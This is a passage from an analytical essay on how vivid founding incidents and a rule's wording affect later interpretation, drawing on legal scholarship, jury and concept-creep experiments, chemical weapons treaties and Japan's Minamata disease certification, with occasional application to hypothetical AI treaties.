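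Legislatures usually look ahead and weigh costs against benefits, which gives them some protection. But Rachlinski says that after a disaster they act much like courts, in that they hear from the people who were harmed and "adopt some measure to prevent precisely the same harm". They also lack one advantage that courts have. Courts in different places can try different rules, and lawyers can then compare the results, whereas a statute stands until the legislature changes it. A treaty written after an AI disaster could have both weaknesses, because its drafters would have one vivid case in mind and states would have to negotiate again to correct the treaty.

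Drafters could also work from an imagined scenario before any disaster happens. Schauer suspects that an unrepresentative real case distorts a rule more than an equally unrepresentative imagined one. He calls this a testable hypothesis but says he will not test it himself.

### Bending a rule on purpose

A judge can also distort a rule without mistaking a vivid case for a typical one. Shahshahani (2021), in *Hard Cases Make Bad Law?*, discusses Cindy Lee Garcia, who took a small part in what she thought was an action film. The film-makers dubbed over her lines with insults to the prophet Muhammad, and she received death threats after the trailer appeared on YouTube. Copyright law does not normally give a minor performer rights over a film. A panel of a U.S. appeals court nonetheless ruled in Garcia's favour in 2014, and a larger panel of the court reversed the decision the next year. Shahshahani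 thinks the first panel twisted the law because of her plight, which copyright law has no way to take into account.

Shahshahani's formal model applies to the park. Suppose each driver has a noise level *x*₁ and a level of need *x*₂, both between 0 and 1. Ideally the park would admit drivers whose need is greater than their noise. But the council can't put need into the rule, perhaps because drivers would lie about it, so it has to set a noise limit *r*. If all combinations of noise and need are equally likely, the best limit is ½, which gives the right result for three drivers in four.

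A magistrate who can change the limit cares about having a good rule and about getting the present case right. The payoff is

*U* = −|*r* − ½| + *e*,

where the magistrate receives *e* only if the present case comes out right. The value of *e* measures how important this case is to the magistrate.

Suppose a man drives into the park to reach a sick child. His noise level is 0.6 and his need is 0.9, so he ought to be admitted, but the limit of 0.5 keeps him out. The magistrate can let him in by raising the limit to 0.6. This makes the rule worse by 0.1, so the magistrate will do it if *e* is more than 0.1. Afterwards, every driver with a noise level between 0.5 and 0.6 can come in, including those with no good reason. If the man's noise level were 0.85, the magistrate would have to raise the limit to 0.85 and would do so only if *e* were more than 0.35. Important cases and close cases are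 therefore more likely to distort the rule, but close cases distort it less.

The magistrate gains nothing by changing a rule that already gives the right result, however important the case is. Founding incidents are often like this. All sixteen rules in the power-station example cover the original attack, so nobody has to change the ban to condemn it. On Shahshahani's account, the danger comes later, when someone sympathetic has broken the rule. Suppose a hospital's AI system breaks a ban while keeping patients alive during a power cut. A tribunal that wants to spare the hospital may say that the ban applies only when there is physical damage, and a less deserving defendant can then rely on the same condition.

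Severe penalties could increase the temptation to narrow a definition. In *When Hard Cases Make Bad Law*, Shahshahani (2025) argues that a strong remedy can lead a court to cut back the underlying right, because it fears having to apply the remedy in a hard case. A red line with heavy penalties and no exceptions gives a tribunal a similar reason to narrow the definition.

The 2021 model also includes a campaigning lawyer who can influence which case makes the law. The lawyer may decline one case, and the next case then sets the rule. With random cases, the limit ends up 1/48 away from the best one on average. A lawyer who wants the best limit will decline any case that would put the limit further away than that. Under the model's assumptions, this lawyer declines about 15% of cases and reduces the average distortion by more than four-fifths.

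Even a lawyer with extreme aims improves the law if they have only modest influence over case selection, because many of the cases that would produce a bad rule for the lawyer would also produce a bad rule for everyone else. But a lawyer with extreme aims and enough power can hold out for a case that puts the law close to where they want it, and the public would then be better off without the lawyer. Although nobody can choose the first AI disaster, campaigners can choose which later incidents to bring to a treaty body. The model suggests that some selection would help, provided that no single group controls it.

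### What people count as a crime

Mock-jury experiments provide more direct evidence of people treating a typical case as the limit of what a definition covers. *When Prior Knowledge and Law Collide* (Smith, 1993) describes a 1991 study in which Smith asked people to list the features of various crimes. They typically described robbery as an armed person taking money or valuables from a home. In law, robbery means taking property from a victim by force or the threat of force. The robber need not be armed, the property need not be valuable, and the crime can happen anywhere.

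Smith then gave people short stories that all met the legal definition of a crime. Some had many of the features people had listed and others had few. People voted guilty significantly more often for the typical crimes. Hearing a judge's instructions, which gave the correct definition, didn't change this. The lists also left out things the law does require, such as the victim's presence during a robbery, so someone who relied on them could wrongly convict as well as wrongly acquit.

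In 1993 Smith reported four experiments on how to correct this. In the first, 85 psychology students listened to recorded instructions and gave verdicts on twelve stories. Six of the stories met the legal definition of burglary, which is entering a building without authority while intending to commit a felony. In a typical one, a man breaks into a house while the owners are on holiday and takes their stereo and jewellery. Another 100 students had rated how typical the burglaries were on a scale from 1 to 7. The four typical stories averaged 6.0 and the two atypical ones 2.4.

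Some of the jurors were told only that the charge was "a serious crime", to keep them from thinking of their own idea of burglary, but they thought of it anyway, and it affected their verdicts. In a later experiment, Smith told jurors to disregard what they already believed about the crime, and that failed too. Verdicts became more accurate when the instructions corrected jurors' existing idea of the crime. So a general reminder to apply the definition may do little to help the people who enforce a red line. Telling them exactly which features of the famous case don't matter would probably help more.

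These jurors had not formed their ideas from one founding incident. Smith suggests that people learn about crimes from films, television, newspapers and conversation. The results are therefore weaker evidence about the effect of a single event, but news coverage of the first AI disaster could shape people's ideas in much the same way.

In *How the Public Defines Terrorism* (2018), Connor Huff and Joshua Kertzer studied a term that people mostly know from the news. They showed 1,400 American adults descriptions of violent incidents and asked whether each was terrorism. This was a *conjoint experiment*, in which researchers vary several details at random to estimate the effect of each. The answers depended on the type of violence, the number of casualties, and how the perpetrator and motive were described. Many definitions of terrorism include a political motive, so people who look for one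 are not necessarily narrowing the term. The perpetrator's religion is more likely to be an incidental feature. However, the experiment measured how the public uses the word, and participants did not have to apply a legal text.

### When categories grow

Other research has found that categories can expand. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari and colleagues showed people a long series of dots ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. For some participants, the researchers gradually cut the share of blue dots from half to 6%. These participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Similarly, when threatening faces and unethical research proposals became rarer, people began to judge milder faces threatening and milder proposals unethical. Warning participants about the effect, or paying them to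 resist it, did not eliminate it.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Smith's results. Levari's participants saw hundreds of examples and had no written definition, while Smith's jurors had a definition and an idea of the typical crime. Both conditions could apply to a red line at different times. Just after a disaster, officials may compare every incident with it. If the ban works and severe incidents become rare, people may start to regard smaller ones as breaches. But a run of severe incidents could make smaller ones seem too minor to count.

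The psychologist Nick Haslam describes a slower kind of expansion in *Concept Creep* (2016). He argues that since the late twentieth century, psychologists' concepts of harm, including abuse, trauma and bullying, have spread *horizontally* to new kinds of behaviour and *vertically* to less severe behaviour. Researchers first used "bullying" for repeated and intentional aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. They later applied it to adults at work and to conduct online, and some stopped insisting on repetition or intent, so the features of the early cases did not become permanent requirements.

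Haslam's examples show that early cases don't always limit a concept. But they are a poor guide to how quickly a legal definition will change, because researchers can widen a concept just by using it differently, and a government can't change its treaty obligations that way.

Nobody appears to have tested people who draft treaties after a founding incident. The experiments concern students and members of the public, and the legal arguments are mainly about judges and legislators. Treaty drafters have more time, expert advice and colleagues from other governments who may remember different incidents. They also have instructions from their governments, which may want a narrow rule. Justin Canfil's trial with lawyers comes closer, but it concerns how people apply a rule to new technology, and experiments on cyberattacks concern how people judge events. Researchers could test drafting directly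 by describing one AI incident to some experienced negotiators and four very different ones to others, then asking each group to draft a ban with the same stated purpose. If vivid cases narrow definitions, the negotiators who saw only one incident should write more of its incidental features into the ban.

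## Does a rule's wording decide whether new technology escapes it?

Drafters who have seen only one incident can still choose words that cover others. The town council, thinking only of the van, might still write "vehicles". New technology is a hard test of such wording, because inventors can produce things the drafters never pictured, sometimes to get round the rule.

*Specific* wording names particular known things, such as delivery vans or a listed chemical. *General* wording names a broad class, such as "vehicles" or "all analogous materials". *Vague* wording, such as "severe" or "noisy", has an unclear boundary. A rule can be general without being vague, or the reverse, though people often call both kinds imprecise. "Anything with wheels" is very general but hardly vague, while "large delivery vans" is fairly specific but leaves unclear how big a van must be to count as large.

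Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, argues that this difference affects how well a treaty handles inventions. A vague rule makes strict and lenient readings equally plausible, so governments with different interests will read it differently. A general rule makes the strict reading more plausible, because a lawyer only has to ask whether the invention is a type of the thing the rule names. A ban on "horse-drawn carriages" would have seemed adequate in 1885, but it would not have covered the first horseless carriage, which appeared the next year. Most people would have agreed that a ban on "vehicles" covered the car. Canfil therefore expects specific wording to work best on familiar technology and worst on novel technology, and general wording to do fairly well on both.

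General wording does not always ensure that a rule covers new technology. Canfil suggests that a plain rule against vehicles would cover even a rocket plane, yet the judges in *McBoyle* excluded an ordinary aeroplane because people should have fair warning of what the law prohibits.

### A contest for 450 lawyers

Canfil tested the theory on 450 people with legal training, whom he recruited through national security law societies at five American law schools. They came from 62 countries, and about two in five said they had practised law. Each wrote a legal opinion for a contest with about $25,000 in prizes. The instructions asked for thirty minutes' work, but the median participant spent more than two hours.

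The scenario takes place in 2039. Every country has joined an Orbital Convention that allows each of them 1,000 "restricted" satellites, while "permitted" satellites do not count towards the limit. One country has invented a satellite called XNS and would break the limit if XNS is restricted. Canfil randomly varied three features of the case, each with two versions, which made 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases:

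- The satellite was either familiar or novel. The familiar XNS returns to its starting point, though less regularly than earlier satellites. The novel one never repeats its path, and it orbits the combined gravity of the Earth, Sun and Moon.
- The Convention used either specific or broader wording. The specific text referred to a satellite's "planetary barycenter", meaning a centre of mass that belongs to a planet. The broader text referred to a "gravitational centerpoint", which need not involve a planet.
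- The client was either a neutral registration authority that wanted an unbiased answer, or the government of the inventing country, which called XNS a top national priority.

Participants said whether the Convention restricted XNS and how confident they were. Canfil combined the two answers into a seven-point score, with higher scores for more restrictive opinions.

Compared with the broader text, specific wording made opinions on the familiar satellite 1.659 points more restrictive and opinions on the novel satellite much more permissive. Canfil reports a figure of −4.837 for the novel satellite, which can't be an average score because the seven-point scale runs from −3 to 3. It is best read as an *interaction*, which measures how much the effect of the wording changed when the satellite was novel. On that reading, specific wording moved opinions on the novel satellite by 1.659 − 4.837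 = −3.178 points. Participants given the specific text typically argued that XNS was permitted and that only a formal amendment could restrict it, while those given the broader text tended to restrict both satellites.

Working for the interested government made little difference to people's answers, shifting scores by −0.272, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but it did change the reasons they gave. Neutral advisers mostly relied on the plain meaning of the text, while advisers to the government warned that a strained reading would damage its credibility.

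The experiment is good evidence that specific wording fails when technology changes in a way the text did not anticipate. It is weaker evidence for the effect of general wording alone, because only two of the broader text's four key provisions used general terms, while the other two used vague ones. Canfil reasons that if the vagueness had mattered more, the government's lawyers would have exploited it, and they didn't. But this evidence is indirect, and a version with only general wording would have settled the question. The lack of a client effect may also be partly because participants knew that a senior law professor would be among the contest's judges. A professor may be less tolerant of a convenient argument than a minister who badly wants the satellite.

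Canfil did not test the effect of a founding incident either. Participants saw a table of past satellites that had all followed repeating paths, an incidental feature that nobody had ever made a condition. With the broader wording, participants on the whole did not treat repetition as a requirement, which is encouraging for anyone who drafts in general terms. But everyone saw the same table, and nobody read about a disaster that had led to the Convention. In a footnote, Canfil accepts that people with very different experiences of a category may disagree about its boundaries, and expects them to disagree less as the wording becomes more general. A vivid disaster could be one of those experiences, so the experiment does not show how broadly people would read general wording after one.

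### Shells and cylinders

Canfil also uses two episodes from the history of chemical weapons, one as a success for general wording and the other as a failure of specific wording. Before either episode, states at the 1899 Hague peace conference agreed to the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, whose text the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes. They promised not to use projectiles "the sole object of which" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases.

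On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. It was the first large chlorine attack of the war. The one declaration that dealt specifically with gas covered only projectiles, so its wording did not cover gas released from cylinders.

No army had gas shells in practical use in 1899, so the delegates were working from an imagined incident, and "projectiles" described the weapon they imagined. Their declaration refers back to one made at St Petersburg in 1868, which condemned weapons that needlessly increase suffering, and chlorine causes the same suffering however it is delivered. The words "sole object" had a clear purpose, because ordinary explosive shells also give off poisonous fumes and the delegates were not trying to abolish artillery. The word "projectiles" has no equally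 obvious justification. The declaration is therefore a strong candidate for paradigm-case narrowing in the text itself, although only the drafting records could show whether someone insisted on the word for another reason.

The delegates used more open wording in another declaration from the same conference, reprinted in Chest of Books' *Declarations Of The Peace Conference At The Hague*. It banned dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". A similar phrase in the gas declaration would probably have covered the cylinders. States may have been more willing to accept open wording in the balloon ban because it lasted only five years.

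A more general rule against gas arguably also existed. According to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899*, the declaration applied older customary rules to one instrument of war. Those rules, which the Hague Regulations also included, prohibited poison and materials that cause unnecessary suffering. A lawyer in 1915 could therefore have argued that the chlorine was illegal as poison, however it was released. The obvious reply was that states would hardly have needed a separate declaration about gas shells if the rule on poison already covered gas. So a specific rule can narrow a general one, because people may take the specific rule as a sign that the general one does not apply.

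### Tear gas in Vietnam

After the First World War, states wrote a much broader rule. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and of all analogous liquids, materials or devices". The Protocol has fewer than 350 words and does not mention how the gas reaches its victims. Armies had used some tear gas in the war, but lethal gases soon overshadowed it, and Canfil found little sign that the negotiators discussed tear gas.

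In March 1965 the press reported that American and South Vietnamese forces had used tear gas in combat. The agents included CS, a newer and much stronger tear gas, and DM, which causes vomiting and so makes it hard to keep a gas mask on. American officials at first treated the complaints as a joke or communist propaganda. They then argued that the gases were more humane than ordinary weapons because they were not designed to kill. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara walked through a cloud of tear gas to show that the effects soon passed.

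The American argument excluded a new case because it lacked one feature of the paradigm case, deadliness. The Protocol does not mention deadliness or lasting injury, but deadliness may not have been incidental, since one reason people hated chlorine and mustard gas was that they killed and maimed. The best answer to the Americans was practical. Soldiers under attack cannot easily tell one gas from another and may reply with something worse, and an army can use tear gas to drive people out of shelter and then shoot them. DM was also known to kill at least 1 to 2 percent of the people exposed to it. Here the memory of the First World War helped the people who wanted a wide reading, because critics associated the new gases with the old ones.

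Canfil's archival research shows that the wording had some effect inside the American government. The United States had helped draft the Protocol but never ratified it, and President Nixon wanted to ratify it before talks on a new treaty. A 1969 review concluded that the balance of opinion probably favoured the restrictive reading. Of America's allies, only Australia and Portugal would openly support the permissive one. Lawyers in the State and Defense Departments thought the restrictive reading was right, and officials worried that other countries would call Americans lawbreakers. In 1975 President Ford signed Executive Order 11850, and the United States joined the Protocol. Canfil counts this as a success for general wording because it led a reluctant great power to give up a useful weapon.

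In the order, the United States renounced only the first use of riot control agents in war, as a matter of national policy. It kept exceptions for "defensive military modes to save lives", such as rescuing downed aircrew, controlling rioting prisoners of war, and stopping attackers who use civilians as a screen. Although the United States mostly changed its behaviour, the Ford administration maintained that the Protocol itself did not cover tear gas.

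Britain fits the theory less well. In 1930 the British government said that the Protocol covered tear gas. Police in Northern Ireland began using CS in the summer of 1969, and in February 1970 the Foreign Secretary, Michael Stewart, told Parliament that the Protocol did not cover CS because it was much less harmful than the tear gases of 1930. A government with an interest in the outcome had argued that a new technology escaped a general rule because it was new, which Canfil's participants were reluctant to do.

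Other governments were divided too. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution in favour of the wide reading by 80 votes to 3, with 36 abstentions. The general wording did produce some convergence, since most states that voted for or against agreed, but many others preferred not to take a position.

Part of the trouble was the word "other", which lawyers could use *ejusdem generis* to limit to gases like the asphyxiating and poisonous ones. The equally authentic French text favours that reading because it uses *similaires*, or "similar". A lawyer could then ask whether tear gas is similar to a gas that fills the lungs with fluid. The word "analogous" raises the same question. Although the Protocol's wording was general, governments could still use its vague terms to narrow it.

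More specific wording did the most to settle whether riot control agents were banned in war. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 explicitly prohibits using them as a "method of warfare" but allows police to use them. The United States still kept the exceptions in its order, because it held that those uses are not a method of warfare. Naming a doubtful case in the text can therefore help a great deal, but only if someone has already thought of it.

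### Novichok and the lists

The Convention is Canfil's example of failure. It runs to about 200 pages, including three lists of chemicals called Schedules, and Canfil describes it as an exhaustive list of banned substances. During the Cold War, Soviet chemists secretly developed a family of nerve agents called novichok. One of these agents poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, but the Schedules did not include it. According to Canfil, other states therefore could not allege a violation. They had to spend two years amending Schedule 1, which lists the most dangerous agents, and they needed Russia's agreement.

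Canfil wrongly writes that the Skripals and four other people died. Coast FM's *Salisbury novichok poisonings Putin morally responsible* reports that the Skripals survived, as did Nick Bailey, a police officer sent to search their home. The only person who died was Dawn Sturgess, who sprayed herself that June with novichok from a perfume bottle her partner had given her. Canfil also wrongly writes that everyone agreed Russia was responsible; Russia rejected the accusation. A British public inquiry concluded much later that Russian military intelligence officers had tried to kill Skripal with President Putin's authorisation, according to Serjeants' Inn Chambers' *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry* (2025).

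The most serious error concerns what the Convention bans. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Convention, publishes its text online. Article II defines chemical weapons to include all toxic chemicals and their precursors, except those intended for purposes the Convention allows and held in types and quantities that suit those purposes. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals by its chemical action on life processes. Lawyers call this definition the *general purpose criterion* because whether a chemical counts as a weapon depends on what people intend to do with it.

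The Schedules, by contrast, list the chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors must check. According to their introduction, reprinted in OPCW (2019), they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The Convention's broad definition of a toxic chemical was already in a United Nations draft from the negotiations, along with a note that the lists are for verification. Novichok was therefore a banned weapon from the day the Convention entered into force, even though it was not in a Schedule.

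The general purpose criterion also leaves a state little room to rely on the *Lotus* presumption. The Convention covers every toxic chemical unless it is intended for one of a few permitted purposes: peaceful uses such as medicine and farming, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. A toxic chemical that nobody has invented yet is already banned unless its owner can point to one of these purposes. The condition on types and quantities makes a false claim harder to sustain, since a state could not plausibly say it needed tonnes of nerve agent for medical research.

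Specialists read the Convention in the same way. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that the criterion exists so that the ban will cover toxic chemicals developed in the future. It applies the criterion to chlorine, which investigators suspected was used in a 2018 attack on the Syrian town of Douma. Industry uses huge amounts of chlorine and no Schedule lists it, but it becomes a chemical weapon as soon as someone releases it to hurt people. The modern ban therefore covers the gas used at Ypres through its general definition.

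Governments accused Russia before the treaty was amended. Kelle (2022), who worked at the OPCW at the time, recounts in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that nine days after the attack, Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was highly likely to be implicated in the use of chemical weapons and had for years failed to declare its development programmes. Russia called the accusation "unfounded" but did not argue that the substance was lawful because no Schedule listed it. Italy described the agent's absence from the Schedules as a challenge to the verification regime, as one would expect if it thought the ban already applied.

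The amendment dealt with that verification problem by adding the new agents to Schedule 1, so that the rules on declarations and inspections applied to any facility that worked with them. It also led governments to argue about how general a list should be. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two families of molecules, each with four variable positions that could hold chains of up to ten carbon atoms. Excluding rings, there are 879 such chains. Two of the positions can each hold any of these chains or a hydrogen atom, which gives 880 × 880 combinations, and the other two can hold 386,760 different pairs. The total is about 300 billion possible molecules. Russia's version of the two families allowed only one or two carbon atoms in each position and covered seven molecules.

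States adopted both proposals in November 2019, after Russia had dropped one disputed group of chemicals, and the new Schedule took effect in June 2020. That August somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another novichok. It combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not in any Schedule, even though the new list covered 300 billion possible molecules. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete. But governments could still invoke the Convention. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other states used its clarification procedure to ask Russia about the poisoning, and 55 states repeated the request the following month.

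A more recent case shows more clearly that states can allege a breach involving an unlisted chemical. Navalny survived the 2020 poisoning and died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026, five European governments announced that laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) called this a breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention and said that poisoning was highly likely to have caused his death. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* names ricin and saxitoxin as the only two toxins in Schedule 1, so epibatidine is not in that schedule. The five governments did not ask for an amendment before alleging the breach. The European Union (2026) raised their findings at the Executive Council in March.

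Russia denied the accusation again, but this time it also disputed the OPCW's jurisdiction. Its representative said that the OPCW could not discuss epibatidine because toxins belong under the separate treaty on biological and toxin weapons, according to Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026). The wording of Article II weighs against this, because it covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production", and the OPCW treats toxins used in violation of the Convention as both chemical and biological weapons. Still, the argument shows that a state that can't claim a general rule doesn't cover a weapon may claim that a different rule applies.

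The accusers have lacked a formal finding against Russia. Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* explains that the OPCW's staff confirmed novichok in 2018 and 2020 but did not formally declare Russia in violation. Any serious penalty would probably need approval from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, doubts that an inspection would find much, because an ordinary laboratory could have made the epibatidine and cleaned up afterwards. Better wording would not have solved any of these problems.

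With the facts corrected, Canfil's two episodes support the theory in a different way. The Convention, the supposed failure, has very general wording, which governments applied to one unlisted weapon after another. Governments disagreed for decades about tear gas under the Protocol, the supposed success. The experiment's main lesson still fits the Schedules, which failed to cover new agents just as the specific version of the Orbital Convention failed to cover new technology.

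A list can also distract people from the general rule beside it. Canfil studied the Convention closely and still mistook the Schedules for the ban. Officials have a more practical reason to make the same mistake. A chemist can work out whether a molecule belongs to a listed family, but Kelle points out that many of the people who carry out the Convention are not chemists and prefer to work from lists. Judging what someone intends to do with an unlisted substance is even harder for them. The people who apply the Convention day to day could therefore come to treat the lists as the limit of the ban, even though the text says otherwise.

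The old picture of a chemical weapon may have a similar effect. According to the OPCW, people commonly imagine a bomb or artillery shell full of poison, which is only a small part of what the Convention prohibits. The negotiators of the 1980s were mainly concerned with war between states, and the text does not mention terrorists. States nevertheless set up an OPCW working group on terrorism within three months of the September 2001 attacks. Kelle wanted them to be equally clear about assassinations, and proposed that their May 2023 review conference reaffirm that the general purpose criterion applies beyond war between states. The conference ended without an agreed final document.

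## What happens to slow harm when the first cases were sudden and severe?

Officials can apply a list instead of the general rule it accompanies, even when they have long known the list is incomplete. This happened in Japan with Minamata disease. The law entitles anyone with the disease to compensation, but the officials who run the scheme have mostly looked for combinations of signs that resemble the worst early cases. The poisoning was slow and widespread, and many people it harmed never developed those combinations.

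### The first patients

From 1932 the Chisso Corporation's factory in Minamata discharged waste water containing methylmercury, which built up in fish and shellfish. Yorifuji (2020) reports in *Lessons From an Early-stage Epidemiological Study of Minamata Disease* that on 1 May 1956 the local health centre was told of two sisters, aged two and five, with unexplained damage to the nervous system. By August local doctors had found 34 cases, 13 of them fatal. The outbreak looked sudden, although the factory had been discharging methylmercury for 24 years.

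Severely poisoned patients lost feeling, coordination, clear speech, hearing and the edges of their field of vision. Doctors call this combination *Hunter-Russell syndrome*, after two doctors in England who had studied factory workers poisoned by methylmercury. *Adverse Effects of Methylmercury* (Grandjean, Satoh and colleagues, 2010) explains that the combination was so unusual that it became a key to diagnosing fully developed poisoning. It helped identify the poison but was much less useful for finding everyone harmed. Grandjean and colleagues think attention to narrow case definitions held back the early research.

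Babies were the first victims to be overlooked. An early study by Kumamoto University concluded that there had been no infant cases, but many children in the area had conditions resembling cerebral palsy. Their mothers had often seemed healthy, and doctors believed that the placenta protected a fetus from poisons. According to Yorifuji, doctors took until December 1962 to diagnose 17 of these children as poisoned in the womb.

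Adults with milder symptoms waited longer. *Health Effects of Methylmercury in Coastal Areas of the Yatsushiro Sea* reports that in 1960 a doctor at Kumamoto University argued that the disease had ended, although nobody had surveyed the coast properly. Chisso kept discharging methylmercury until 1968.

### What the door-to-door surveys found

The second outbreak, in Niigata in 1965, came from another company's factory that used the same process. This time researchers searched for patients, as the Niigata District Court judgment *水俣病認定申請棄却処分取消等請求事件* (Courts of Japan, 2026) describes. Doctors and students from Niigata University visited 412 households in June, and public health nurses then visited 3,849 more in the surrounding area. They asked about symptoms and how much river fish people ate, and tested the hair of 300 people for mercury. The university's investigations found 26 patients.

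Surveys in Niigata also found people whose only sign was disturbed sensation. A count that starts with severe hospital cases would probably miss them. A second incident that differs from the first can show which features of the first were incidental, as Niigata did for the graver signs of Minamata disease, but officials still had to act on that evidence.

Kumamoto Prefecture carried out its own survey between 1971 and 1974 and identified only 158 patients. It did not publish the results until 2015, by which time it had recognised more than 1,790 people.

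### From a definition to a checklist

Japanese law began with a broad idea of Minamata disease. The Supreme Court of Japan's 2013 judgment, *Case to seek revocation of the disposition rejecting the claim for certification*, traces the legal history. In 1969 an expert committee proposed defining the disease as a nervous system disease caused by eating fish and shellfish containing organic mercury. That year's relief law, and the compensation law that replaced it in 1973, named the disease without defining it. Under 1971 guidance, officials were to certify an applicant who was at least as likely as not to have it.

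In 1977 the Environment Agency issued more detailed criteria drawn up by a panel of 17 specialists. The panel reasoned that numbness or poor balance alone could have many causes, so doctors should consider all the evidence together. It listed four combinations of symptoms, all including disturbed sensation, that would generally count as Minamata disease. The simplest added *ataxia*, or loss of coordination, and the others added signs such as a narrowed field of vision or poor balance.

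The criteria say that four combinations generally count, but they don't rule out others. Officials applied them as if a second sign were required, and people usually summarise them that way. In Hart's terms, officials treated the panel's core of settled cases as the whole rule.

Officials also limited certification by place. According to the *Survey of the Extent of the Persisting Effects of Methylmercury Pollution*, applicants had to have lived in a designated area for at least a year before 1968. The government drew this area around the places where doctors had found severe victims, not from a study of who had eaten the fish. One result was an isolated patch of designated land in the city of Akune. The compensation law requires a designated area to have a "high incidence" of the disease, which is circular, because recorded incidence stays low in a village where nobody looks for mild cases.

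The certification committee seems to have been stricter still. *An Appraisal on the Judgements of the Kumamoto Minamata Disease Certification Commission* (Miyai, 1997) reanalysed the records of 3,870 applicants whom the committee had examined between August 1975 and April 1981. The committee had certified 340 (8.8%). Applying the 1977 criteria, Miyai found that 947 were likely to have the disease. Miyai gives this as 27.9%, but 947 is only 24.5% of 3,870, so the percentage must be based on fewer records, about 3,400. By the raw counts, the committee certified little more than a third as many people as the criteria seemed to support.

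The gap isn't explained by some of these examinations taking place before the 1977 criteria existed, because the earlier guidance was more generous. A better objection is that a statistical reanalysis could miss good reasons a committee may have had for attributing someone's signs to another illness, but the committee would have needed such reasons for about 600 people.

### Counting the people outside

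By 2007 the authorities had certified 2,268 people, although more than 17,000 had applied before 1999. Jiji Press' *Ceremony Held on 70th Anniv. Of Minamata Disease Recognition* (2026) puts the total for Kumamoto and Kagoshima prefectures at 2,284 by the end of March 2026, an increase of 16 in about 19 years. Niigata had recognised 717 people from 2,767 applications, according to The Nation's *Ceremony marks 60 yrs since Niigata Minamata Disease recognition*. These figures don't show how many refusals were wrong, because some applicants were ill for other reasons and some applied more than once.

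The government has meanwhile helped many uncertified people through separate schemes. A 1995 settlement partly compensated 8,831 people whose health problems included disturbed sensation. A relief law followed in 2009, and about 60,000 people had come forward by the end of 2012. The Japan Times' *Minamata criteria slammed* (2010) gives the terms as a lump sum of ¥2.1 million and a monthly medical allowance. According to the Daily Journal, about 38,000 people qualified for a payment or medical benefits, while officials rejected nearly 9,700 because of their age or where they had lived. The government was therefore willing to pay people who had only the milder sign, as long as it did not have to certify them.

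Doctors examined 973 people from the polluted area for the 2009 *Survey* and found some disturbance of touch or pain in 882 of them. This does not show how common the damage was, because the survey was aimed at people who hoped for certification, and people with symptoms had an obvious reason to volunteer. Of the 1,700 people who applied to take part, the organisers invited the first 1,420, and 1,044 came.

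Comparisons among the survey's participants are more informative. Those from different parts of the coast had similar patterns of symptoms. If the designated boundary followed the real limit of the poisoning, the pattern should change with distance from Minamata. Participants who reported eating the most fish also had the most severe symptoms, but they were all recalling what they ate decades earlier, and those who felt ill may have remembered eating more.

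Later surveys dealt with the selection problem more directly. *Health Effects of Methylmercury* describes how doctors examined residents of three districts outside the designated area between 2015 and 2017. In Miyanokawachi, 41 of the 70 people included in the analysis (58.6%) had disturbed sensation that was worst in their hands and feet. Up to 98 other eligible residents had not taken part. Even if none of them had the sign, the rate would be 24.4% (41 of 168), about 17 times the 1.4% in an unpolluted district.

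The comparison is weaker than this suggests, because the 1.4% is one person out of 70, and few people in the unpolluted district took part. The doctors also knew which district they were in. Still, the calculation shows that volunteering alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

### The case for the criteria

The best defence of the criteria is that sensory loss is common in other conditions, such as diabetes and worn joints in the neck. Doctors test for it by touching the skin and asking what the patient feels, so the result depends on the patient's answers. Mercury is a more likely cause when a patient has a combination of signs, and requiring one allows officials to decide quickly. Compensation schemes also need a boundary, or they will pay people whom the pollution did not harm.

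In the Niigata case, the authorities added evidence from autopsies. The pathologist Eto and colleagues had studied 21 people exposed to mercury whose only sign was sensory loss. Just two had the pattern of damage to the brain and nerves that Eto expected from methylmercury, and Eto doubted that mercury had caused the sensory loss even in those two. The court replied that if someone could have the pattern without having the disease, the pattern was a doubtful test for the disease. It also thought a pathologist could miss slight damage.

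The claimants' answer relied on statistics. In 1998 a committee of the Japanese Society of Psychiatry and Neurology compared people from polluted and unpolluted places. It left out certified patients and people with certain graver signs, so as to isolate sensory loss:

| | Sensory loss | No sensory loss |
|---|---|---|
| Polluted places | 78 | 685 |
| Unpolluted places | 16 | 15,800 |

The odds of sensory loss were 78 to 685 in the polluted places and 16 to 15,800 in the others. The ratio between them is

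(78 × 15,800) ÷ (16 × 685) ≈ 112.

If the comparison is fair, about (112 − 1) ÷ 112, or 99%, of the people with sensory loss in the polluted places would not have had it without the mercury. Mercury is by far the most likely cause among people who ate the fish, because the many other causes of sensory loss are rare in the general population.

The figures came from different surveys, and in one of the unpolluted places nurses interviewed residents first and doctors examined only those with complaints, which may have missed mild cases and made the ratio too high. However, specialists who examined 1,270 older people elsewhere in Kumamoto Prefecture found sensory loss in the limbs of only three. The court also made a comparison that favoured the authorities, using a district that may itself have had some pollution. The share attributable to mercury fell only to about 77%.

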